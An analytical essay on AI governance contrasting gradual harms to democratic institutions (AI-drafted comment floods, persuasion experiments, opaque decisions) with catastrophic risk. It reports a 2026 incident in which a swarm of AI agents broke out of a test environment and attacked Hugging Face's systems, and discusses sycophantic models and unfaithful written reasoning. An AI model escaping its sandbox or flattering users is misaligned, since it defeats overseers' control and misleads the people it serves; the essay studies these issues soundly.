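# Gradual harms to democracy and institutions versus catastrophic risk in AI governance

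## Two kinds of harm and why AI governance separates them

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. The people who write these rules must decide which harms to prevent, and most take one of two approaches. Some rules focus on sudden disasters, such as weapons made with AI help, very large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Others also cover the slower damage that everyday use of AI can do to elections, courts, public offices and the press.

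Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In one, a small group with little laboratory training uses an AI model to help make a dangerous pathogen, releases it, and kills thousands of people. In the other, a public agency invites comments on a proposed regulation, and thousands of people send letters that an AI system drafted for them. Every sender is a real person, nobody has broken a law, and each letter is coherent and polite. Yet the officials who read them can no longer tell what the public wants. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues explain why in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026. Officials have long treated fluent writing, orderly argument and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care. Once AI supplies all of these with almost no effort from the senders, they no longer indicate much, even if the agency verifies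 every identity.

The pathogen is an example of catastrophic risk, the risk of sudden, very large harm. Lawmakers who use the term set their own thresholds. California's frontier AI law, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The letters are an example of gradual harm, which builds up from many ordinary uses of AI, even if none is serious on its own. The letters damage an institution, in this case a public comment process. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and shared expectations, such as a court, an election or a university.

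Real events are harder to classify. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution authority for much of the Los Angeles region, voted 7–5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 opposing emails had arrived through CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report reprinted by Government Technology. An ordinary agenda item draws a handful of emails. Planning Magazine reported that the agency contacted roughly 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent anything.

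Five replies prove very little, and the agency never established that AI wrote the messages. No one can show that the emails decided the vote, either. The consultant behind the campaign said that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge. Still, the board had no good way of knowing how many Californians endorsed the 20,000 messages it received.

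A smaller Irish case comes closer to the imagined one. The Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which handles appeals over requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes staff who found some AI-written appeals so long that staff risked missing the point. The office had evidence that many more people were using AI to write, but none of automated appeals. Each appeal still costs €50. One official worried that moving everyone to a web form would exclude people who are less comfortable online.

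Evidence from US federal agencies counts against any claim that public comment has already collapsed. Under a procedure called notice-and-comment, agencies publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider the public's views before finishing it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million such comments from 2016 to 2026. About 30 percent of commenters brought specialised knowledge, and agencies copied wording from 26 percent of the comments matched to newly added provisions. This ten-year record could hide a recent decline. Mass campaigns, however, are older than chatbots. A single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew 25 million comments, many of them from templates. AI can also make government easier to access. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) found 84 potential cases of AI-driven surges in demand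 on public services across 11 jurisdictions, and it counts easier access as a real gain for citizens.

### Speed, size, reversibility and blame

A harm can be sudden, huge, permanent or somebody's fault, and it can easily have some of these four properties without the others. People often talk as if a catastrophe had all four and gradual harm had none.

Speed of onset is the time between a cause and its visible damage, and size is the total damage. Climate change is slow and enormous, and the South Coast vote shows how an AI harm could be both. The air district estimated that its rules would avert nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. If the emails did tip the vote, which is far from certain, the eventual toll would be about fifty times the death threshold for a catastrophe in California's law, yet no single death would look like an AI incident. An AI harm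 can also be sudden and relatively small. In January 2024, days before a primary, AI-generated robocalls in Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them to save their vote for November.

A harm is reversible if people can undo the damage. Nobody recovers from extinction, while the South Coast board can vote again, although a second vote will not cure the asthma people developed in the meantime. Repair gets much harder when the harm weakens the people who would do the repairing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that a society whose regulators and public debate have decayed is less able to deal with a sudden danger from more advanced AI. They also point out that writers on existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, describe both a sudden and a gradual route to it. The sudden route is a loss of control. In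 the gradual route, known as gradual disempowerment, people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their labour and participation.

The two cases also differ in who can be blamed. The pathogen case has a culprit and a developer whose model helped. In the case of the letters, a client, a consultant, a platform, a model developer and thousands of willing senders each did something small and permissible. But sudden catastrophes can lack a culprit too, so this also fails to set slow harm apart. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give the First World War as an example in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. On one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables worked as designed but forced Europe's governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to widen a war that few of them had wanted.

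Harms also differ in whether they fall on individuals or institutions. Fraud and discrimination harm individuals, sometimes in very large numbers. Brauner and Chan (2023) recount in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* how the Dutch tax authority used AI-made risk profiles, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments, pushing tens of thousands of them into poverty. Each of those families can describe its injury and ask for redress, but when officials can no longer learn anything from a public comment process, no particular person has a claim to bring. The two kinds of harm also feed each other. For example, a misleading message wrongs the voter who receives it, and enough such messages can distort an election.

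### Models, products and uses

AI rules can apply to a model, a product or a use. A model is the trained system. A product is something a company builds on a model, such as a chatbot or a letter-writing platform. A use is what somebody does with the product, for instance when a tax office scores claimants for fraud.

AI laws often refer to frontier models and general-purpose AI models. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models, and some legislators define them by the amount of computation used in training. "General-purpose AI model" is the European Union's legal term for a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Rules on either kind mostly bind the developer, which appeals to regulators because few companies train such models and many products depend on them.

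Model-level rules suit catastrophic risks far better than gradual harms to institutions. A developer can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and can withhold the model if it does. The developer has no comparable test for the South Coast emails. An email opposing a fee on water heaters is harmless, and any sensible safety filter would allow all 20,000 of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue more generally that a developer can train a model to avoid a toxic answer, but a million coherent, policy-compliant submissions can still overwhelm an agency.

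Rules on products or uses would have been more useful here. A 2019 California law already requires automated accounts to identify themselves as bots when they try to influence people on political or commercial matters. But it does not mention AI, and an email in a resident's name is not obviously a bot account. The air district has been considering a rule of its own, a check that a human sent each comment. Even such rules tend to work case by case. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks offer only limited tools for judging the combined effect of many separate uses on an institution.

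A transparency regime is a set of rules or commitments that makes developers or users of AI disclose information to the public or to regulators. Its usefulness depends heavily on where it applies, because disclosure about a model can show outsiders which dangers the developer tested for but won't reveal to an air quality board who wrote the mail it receives.

### From accidents and misuse to the extinction statement

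The separation began with a different pair of categories. By 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk sorted it into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. People who look only at that step will choose remedies that fit it, such as better engineering or punishment for the culprit.

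They proposed a third category, structural risk: harm that arises because a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, or because existing pressures push people into using it dangerously. They compared it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. They applied this to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car's vision system, which at first seemed to be at fault, had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

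Most gradual harm to institutions is structural in this sense, but structural risk is a broader category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example was nuclear deterrence, where better AI surveillance might tempt a frightened government to strike first, which would not be a gradual harm. Some people also dislike the word's implications for responsibility. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people can assign plenty of blame for an "accident", as they did to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

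The dispute became public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did company executives. Critics responded within days. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, and that the most likely danger came from people who use AI to gather wealth and power, including some of the signatories. Other critics made stronger charges, which Sætra and Danaher (2023) recorded in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. These critics said the warnings were speculative, drew attention away from real harms such as bias and lost privacy, and were a tactic against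 regulation.

Brauner and Chan, who had helped to draft the statement and gather signatures, replied that most signatories were academics with no job in the industry. They also thought the choice was a false one. Present harms and extinction risk shared causes, among them competitive pressure, weak accountability and the fact that nobody knew how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. (Which harms should in fact come first is a question with better arguments on both sides than the 2023 exchange produced.)

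That dispute was mainly about present versus future harms, which is different from the distinction between gradual and sudden ones. Bias in a welfare system was a present harm to individuals, while extinction was a future harm to everybody. Slow damage to institutions had perhaps begun, with the worst still to come, so it didn't fit neatly into either side's concerns, and both sides gave it rather little attention.

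### The renewed argument of September 2026

Concern about catastrophe then declined for a while. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, blamed this on sensational voices that had dominated in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable. In the same essay, published in January, he judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been in 2023 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

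That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), that called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also urged the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

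In their 2023 reply, Lazar and colleagues supposed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. That assumption has held up poorly, because by September 2026 laboratory leaders could cite an incident in their own industry. The reply's other argument, about who holds power over the technology and who defines its dangers, does not depend on how soon runaway AI might arrive, and it was raised again within weeks.

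Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, asked what AI was already doing to people and their rights while the warnings filled the news. They object to treating risk as an objective property of a model, because somebody has to choose what to name, measure and address, and the companies, governments and academics who list AI risks have their own purposes and incentives. When risk is treated as a property of the model, managing it becomes a job for the laboratories and the technical experts who evaluate their systems, and questions about rights, accountability and remedy get less attention. Their evidence includes the Hugging Face attack. The outside investigators excluded governance from their inquiry, yet their report describes several human decisions that contributed to the breach.

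This argument is about framing and does not show that Amodei or Pachocki was wrong about the danger. Amodei's plan would give evaluators from outside the laboratories the same access as an employee, and he wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. But the evaluators would check safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training, that is, whether the systems act as their makers intend, so they would have had nothing to report about the South Coast emails.

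## How ordinary AI use can weaken institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe what can go wrong inside a public body such as the South Coast air district using a model of government that the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch developed in the 1960s.

### Government as a loop

This model treats government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people tell the state what they want or know through votes, lawsuits, petitions, protests, public comments and calls to government offices. In the processing stage, legislators, judges and officials weigh these demands and decide. In the feedback stage, they publish, explain and enforce their decisions. People may then appeal, complain or vote differently, which starts the loop again.

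The connections between the stages matter as much as the stages themselves. An agency can read every letter carefully and still decide badly because the letters no longer reflect what people think. Even a sound decision does little for a citizen who can't find out the reasons for it and so can't challenge it. Organised and wealthy groups have always had better access to the loop, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't claim that it used to work fairly. They argue that AI can make this worse by changing how hard it is to take part, give attention and supervise.

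They list seven ways this could happen. One, the concentration of power as AI replaces people's work and participation, applies to every stage and is part of a larger argument about the economy. The other six are more specific.

According to the draft, training models to behave better, known as alignment training, cannot prevent some of these failures and helps to cause others. Developers already put a lot of work into this training. Usually, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

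### Narrower ideas and harder beliefs

The narrowing of public ideas begins in training. Raters and safety rules penalise answers that look unhelpful or controversial, so the model's answers cover a smaller range of ideas than the text it learned from. People then use the model to summarise issues, draft speeches and prepare policy memos, which take on its usual way of describing the problem. This can matter even if nobody changes sides. Research has long found that the news media rarely convert people directly, but do influence which issues people think about and how they describe them. If a thousand local councillors ask the same model about housing, they may still disagree about what to do, but all choose from the same short list of options.

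This requires many people to rely on a few similarly trained models and mostly accept their framing. The privacy of the conversations also matters, because a rival newspaper can publicly point out a slanted story, but nobody else sees the councillor's chat.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that commercial competition should push developers towards variety, because a model that offers only safe, average ideas is of little use to scientists. But they expect this pressure to be weak in government communications, legal and compliance work and everyday questions, where buyers prefer consistent wording that won't get them into trouble. They seem right about what such buyers want, but government offices were producing cautious, uniform prose long before chatbots, so it's unclear how much narrowing AI adds.

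The same training can also drive people further apart. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, which teaches models sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On contested political questions, there is often no agreed right answer to correct the habit. An assistant that remembers its user's views from month to month can build on them in every conversation and answer each doubt the user raises. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but the authors regard this as a partial fix because the incentives that produced the sycophancy remain.

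A population could have both problems at once, with everyone adopting the same vocabulary while growing more certain of opposite conclusions. But beliefs will harden only if three demanding conditions are met: assistants displace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, personalisation and long-term memory are widely used, and companies gain more from keeping users than from correcting them.

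The paper acknowledges that earlier fears about online "filter bubbles" were overstated, and that people sort themselves by politics more in person than online. It also acknowledges that an assistant could reduce polarisation by using what it knows about a user's concerns to put an opponent's case in terms the user will take seriously. However, according to the paper, companies are unlikely to build assistants this way without a business reason. This objection is more about companies than the technology, and a developer could settle it by changing what it rewards.

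### Values that come with the software

The developer of a frontier model typically writes a document, often called a constitution or model specification, that sets out how the model should behave, including what it should refuse and how it should treat sensitive topics, and then trains the model to follow it. A ministry that buys the model to draft advice or answer citizens also adopts these choices, although no legislature voted on them.

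Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the influence of an AI model's values with a country's dependence on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. If someone threatens to cut a country off from SWIFT, its government knows that it is under pressure. The same is true of dependence on chips and cloud computing. But a model's values can make an option look unreasonable while the service keeps running, so officials may never notice the influence.

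The danger arises only if the developer alone controls the document and the government lacks the skill or the mandate to change the defaults. The paper gives several reasons these conditions may not hold. Developers revise their constitutions under political and commercial pressure. Buyers can often customise a model with standing instructions or further training. A government can also avoid the developer's service by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One capable country could adapt such a model for a whole region.

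They reply that chips still come from a few suppliers, that support and guarantees from commercial providers make the default product the easy choice, and that somebody in the region must still decide whose values to build into the system. This leaves a real but uneven risk, mostly for states with little technical capacity or no political process for making that decision.

The draft classes this failure, along with the narrowing of ideas and the hardening of beliefs, as a result of alignment training, because it arises when the model follows its constitution exactly. That label fits less well here, since a model without such training would still pick up values from the text it learned from, and nobody would have written them down. If the model has a published constitution, the ministry can at least read it before signing the contract.

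### Agencies that cannot keep up

Overloaded agencies would remain a problem even if every model behaved perfectly. Writing a comment, filing an appeal or requesting public records takes effort, which has kept the number of submissions roughly within what officials can read. People can exceed that limit even without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that some, including Maricopa County's in Arizona, had to move staff from election work to finding documents.

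AI removes most of the effort of writing a submission to an agency. It can also make every submission different, so officials can't group identical letters and read one, as they can with a template campaign. The agency is then overloaded if it must process what it receives, its capacity to read stays about the same, and it can't reliably sort the submissions. Each sender also has a reason to send more because others are doing so. Game theorists call this a congestion game, as when drivers each pick the fastest road and together jam it.

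Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) note in the definitions of *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system may not behave well even when each of its parts does. Courts could face this problem. Arbel (2025) notes in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that high barriers keep most people with a legal claim from pursuing it. AI sharply reduces the cost of producing legal documents, so many more people might bring their claims. Arbel warns that this wider access to justice may make the courts worse at delivering it.

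An example with invented numbers shows how quickly an agency can fall behind. Suppose its staff have 500 hours a month to read public comments and spend half an hour on each, so they can read 1,000 a month. Normally 900 arrive, and the staff keep up. Then an advocacy campaign starts generating comments with AI, and the monthly total rises to 9,000. The campaign sends 8,100 of these, while the other 900 still come from people writing on their own account.

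The backlog grows by 8,000 comments a month, so a three-month campaign leaves 24,000 unread. After the campaign, the agency again receives 900 comments a month and can read 1,000, so it clears only 100 from the backlog each month and needs 20 years to catch up. If staff instead read every comment as it arrives during the campaign, they have a little over three minutes for each one.

The agency could also use AI. If good summaries cut the reading time to three minutes per comment, the same staff could handle 10,000 comments a month and no backlog would form. This is the best reason to doubt that agencies will collapse, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raise it themselves. They answer that any tool that sorts or condenses comments also determines who gets heard.

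A filter shows the problem most clearly because it can make two kinds of error. It can reject a real person's comment (a false positive) or let a campaign comment through (a false negative). A stricter setting produces more false positives but fewer false negatives. Suppose a lenient filter wrongly rejects 2 percent of the independent comments and stops 60 percent of the campaign's, while a strict one wrongly rejects 25 percent and stops 96 percent.

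| Each month (illustrative numbers) | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent comments rejected, out of 900 | 0 | 18 | 225 |
| Campaign comments let through, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 3,240 | 324 |
| Comments left for staff to read | 9,000 | 4,122 | 999 |
| Comments added to the backlog | 8,000 | 3,122 | 0 |

Only the strict filter limits the staff's reading to no more than 1,000 comments. However, it excludes a quarter of the people who wrote independently, and almost a third of the comments the staff read still come from the campaign.

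The 225 rejected people are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose 300 of the 900 used AI to help them write, perhaps because English is their second language or they find formal letters difficult. A filter for AI-written text might reject 180 of these and only 45 of the other 600. People who used AI would then be eight times as likely to lose their say as those who didn't.

Instead of using filters, an agency could make submissions take effort again, through complicated forms, a fee or a paid fast lane. These measures would reduce the flood, but they favour campaigns that can hire someone to handle them. A person who works nights and has no printer may give up. The Irish appeals office that stopped accepting email made a mild version of this choice. At the extreme, the authors fear, agencies will ignore whole categories of comment or ask for rules that suspend their duty to respond.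 Agencies could also invite randomly selected citizens to deliberate, which is much harder to flood, though they would still need to check that the participants were real people.

### Content that is cheaper to make than to check

A similar imbalance affects the press and public debate. A plausible text, recording or video now costs almost nothing to produce, while correcting it requires finding the different versions, establishing where they came from, writing a reply and getting that reply to the same audience in time. Even bad fakes take work to rebut. In March 2022 a crude video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, calling for surrender. People quickly exposed it, but the Ukrainian government still had to respond in the early weeks of an invasion. The video predates today's general-purpose AI tools, so it illustrates the imbalance but provides little evidence of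 how much those tools have worsened it.

The failure occurs when material arrives faster than journalists, platforms and officials can check it and spread corrections. Automated ranking makes this worse because a platform that can't review most posts has to promote them by signals such as engagement and repetition, which are easy to fake in bulk. The truth may not come out until after the vote.

Better-behaved models help only a little. A developer can train a model to refuse to clone a politician's voice, which would have stopped the New Hampshire robocalls if the caller had used that model. But large amounts of plausible material take just as long to check even when they are honest. As a counterexample to their own pessimism, the authors cite "humor over rumor", a Covid-19 strategy in which public agencies answered hoaxes within minutes with accurate material that people wanted to share.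 They consider it a partial success and expect larger volumes of hoaxes to test it.

Persily (2026), in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, points to a benefit of the same low costs. A challenger with no money for advertisements, a jingle or phone volunteers can use AI to compete with a well-funded incumbent. This complicates the flood argument, because if true and lawful material can do the damage, it's hard to tell whether extra speech burdens democracy or lets a new candidate be heard. The argument is much stronger for fabricated evidence, where the effort spent checking is wasted.

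### Decisions nobody can audit

Appeals and audits depend on someone's ability to reconstruct how an official reached a decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI could defeat them when three conditions combine:

- Nobody can verify the system's explanation of itself. A model can write out its reasoning step by step, but that text may not match the computation behind the answer, and no lawyer can cross-examine a model as they would a witness.
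- The system makes too many decisions for people to review. A caseworker handles hundreds of cases, an AI system perhaps millions.
- Trade secrets, contracts or privacy law keep the model and its training data away from investigators.

According to the paper, institutions might cope with any one of these harms alone. Together, the harms could leave a claimant unable to contest a refused benefit and a regulator unable to prove that a company broke the law.

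People can be opaque too, as the draft acknowledges, and a caseworker may act on a hunch and write nothing down. But a court can summon the caseworker, who has a reputation and a job to lose. Another possible answer is to have AI systems audit other AI systems. The draft argues that this requires reliable explanations and good anomaly detection, which are harder to build than the decision-making system itself, and that a person must still understand and trust the auditor.

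Ordinary sampling partly answers this worry. Reviewers who examine a few hundred randomly chosen benefit decisions in depth can estimate how often the system gets them wrong, even if it has made millions. But the worry remains for a claimant who wants to know why she was refused, because an overall error rate doesn't explain her case.

Alignment research would help more here than with overloaded agencies. If a model's written reasoning reliably matched its real reasoning, the first of the three conditions would disappear. Legislators and the officials who write contracts would still need to address the volume and the secrecy.

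A more general objection to the whole list, in the tradition of the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that societies adapt without a plan, as they did to the printing press and the internet. On this view, early intervention may rest on bad guesses about what societies will need. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have years to adapt where they used to have decades, and that AI may weaken the organisations that would do the adapting. The first point is a good one, but the second assumes much of what they are trying to establish in the draft.

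### The claim that AI destroys institutions by design

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), both law professors at Boston University, go much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that the harm follows from the design of AI, even when people use it as intended, whereas in the loop model the harm depends on conditions that may not hold.

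Their argument rests on a distinction between institutions and organisations. Medicine is an institution, and a hospital is an organisation that puts medicine's norms into practice. People maintain the institution through daily contact, as juniors learn from seniors, colleagues argue and the rules slowly change. A hospital could therefore treat more patients each year while medicine as an institution decayed.

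Hartzog and Silbey then argue that AI systems invite people to hand over work that institutions need them to do themselves. Design scholars call such an invitation an affordance. A coffee mug, for example, invites people to lift it to their mouths. Hartzog and Silbey say that handing over this work does damage in three ways.

The first harm is the loss of expertise. If the AI does a task well, staff stop practising it, managers save money by replacing them, and employees no longer pass on what they know to their successors. If it does the task badly, staff lose time finding and fixing errors. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, have reported that its AI system Elsa invents studies. A weakness of this argument is that both success and failure count against AI, so it's hard to think of a result that would count in its favour. The part about success is more interesting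 because it becomes stronger as models improve.

AI also short-circuits decisions, in their phrase. When software chooses which medical bills an insurer will pay, the patient learns that her costs have gone up but may never learn whether there was a good reason. Somebody chose who should bear the cost, but the program hides that choice. Similarly, a judge who bases a long sentence on an AI calculation can't explain the sentence to the defendant, who can't tell whether another person would have received the same one.

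Institutions also need people who will say no. The paper gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to pass on a warning of American missiles. The warning turned out to be a system error. The paper argues that an AI system has nothing at stake and no reason to challenge its superiors. It adds that AI systems rarely produce truly original ideas, but that no longer fairly describes the strongest models in late 2026.

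Hartzog and Silbey's last charge is that AI isolates people. They draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued in *Bowling Alone* that communities depend on a general expectation that favours will eventually be returned. People build this trust through repeated dealings, including awkward ones. An agreeable chatbot can replace some of those dealings and make the rest seem harder. But the decline Putnam described began in the 1960s, and Hartzog and Silbey accept that the internet and smartphones had already removed many everyday contacts. They offer little evidence of how much AI adds to this isolation.

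### Compared to what?

In January 2026, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objected that Hartzog and Silbey never quite name the baseline they use to judge whether AI destroys institutions (his abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). They seem to compare institutions that use AI with ideal ones, where courts always hold power to account and universities pursue free inquiry. Actual courts and universities often fall short of this. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been fragile for some time, but Perlman thinks they should have examined how bad things already were and where AI might help.

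Perlman's clearest case is legal advice. An AI system that makes mistakes is worse than a competent lawyer, but many people can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise get no help at all. The constitutional scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, notes that Suffolk is an enthusiastic adopter of AI. He also notes that Perlman disclosed using Anthropic's model Claude to help draft the reply, but neither fact weakens Perlman's question.

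Whether AI has damaged the agency in this example depends partly on the comparison one makes, and a critic ought to name it. Suppose the 300 people who used AI to write their comments would never have written without it. Before AI, then, the agency heard from 600 people. With the strict filter in place it hears from 675, which is 75 more than before AI but 225 fewer than in the month before the campaign. By either comparison, the 45 people who wrote without any help and were rejected are worse off, and the staff now have 324 campaign comments mixed in with the rest.

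Horwitz finds the baseline question fair but somewhat beside the point. He values Hartzog and Silbey's paper for looking past what institutions produce to the roles, rules and loyalties that hold them together. His own objection is that AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun. His example is the 2020 revolt of New York Times staff against the opinion editor James Bennet, in which he says people had already stopped respecting the newspaper's internal divisions and its publisher gave way. Hartzog and Silbey can accept part of this, since they say that removing AI would not necessarily repair institutions. But his objection makes the word "destroys" hard to defend, because it leaves open how much of the damage AI would be responsible for.

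Horwitz also suggests that the two sides apply different decision rules. Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits for each use. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as taking a precautionary approach, which makes sense when a loss would be both catastrophic and irreversible. They would then need to show that institutions can't recover, but they mostly rely on metaphors such as cancer. They also praise institutions for their ability to adapt, which suggests that institutions could recover.

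In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI critic Marcus admired Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wanted the word "generative" in its title, because he thinks the critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. The word would be an awkward fit, because the paper explicitly includes predictive systems such as facial recognition, and some of its legal examples, including the scoring of defendants for bail, involve systems older than chatbots.

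The podcast interview *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses the gap between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, which include electoral reform, local action and bans on particular practices such as facial recognition surveillance. It also covers the case for tools built for one institution instead of general-purpose ones. If such tools can be safe, the fault lies in how organisations choose and use AI, and the paper's claim about AI's basic design is too broad. A report on the legal industry from the website AI as Normal Technology supports this view, arguing that the result depends on how institutions respond. Some responses make legal help better and easier to get, while others make legal documents cheaper without giving clients the results they want.

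The loop model is a better guide than the claim that AI by its nature dooms institutions, because someone can go to a particular agency and check whether its staff time is fixed, whether it has a duty to respond and whether it can inspect the inner workings of the software it bought. The claim that AI dooms institutions fails because it has no stated baseline, gives no way to separate AI's effects from an older decline, and is framed so that no result would count against it.

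The argument about expertise still holds, but only conditionally. If an organisation gives AI the work through which its junior staff learn, it can lose skills that it will later need to supervise the AI. This concern applies despite Perlman's question, because even a mediocre agency has to train new officials. An agency that uses a model to read the comments it receives may get faster and better summaries for ten years, and then find that nobody on the staff can tell when a summary is wrong.

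## What has been measured so far

Researchers know much more about whether a chatbot can change one person's mind than about whether AI has damaged an election, a court or a newspaper. To test persuasion, they randomly assign some volunteers to a persuasive conversation and the rest to another activity, then compare their opinions. They can't randomly assign AI to the world's courts in the same way, so the evidence on institutions consists mostly of counts, such as how many court filings contain AI-generated text.

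### Persuasion in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) describes the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults each rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

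Giving the models personal information about participants added less than one point, although many people worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion could add more, and it raised one small, freely available model from roughly 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. People with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large developer's permission.

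The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Of the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, 81 percent were accurate. But a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was only 62 percent accurate when told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent when given other instructions. The errors look like a side effect of producing so many claims, since a model told to make things up produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive.

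In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. In the American experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points. Video advertisements typically have smaller effects than any of these.

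Factual claims about policy again persuaded people more than talk about personality, and some of those claims were again false. In all three countries, the models that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it's unclear how well the results apply to a real campaign.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the UK researchers Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set chatbots against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The chatbots still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Most of the advantage seems to come from how much text the chatbots produce. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54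 words, while a model produced almost 300 at once. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The same persuasive skill can also serve a good cause. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

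In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The instructions to the AI that changed opinions most produced the fewest signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters without changing anyone's mind. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the experiments give no reason to expect similar effects on more demanding actions.

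Most of the change in opinion wears off.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 77,000 UK adults | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Lin and colleagues, national elections | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points for AI; none detectable for people |
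| The same team's charity experiment | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

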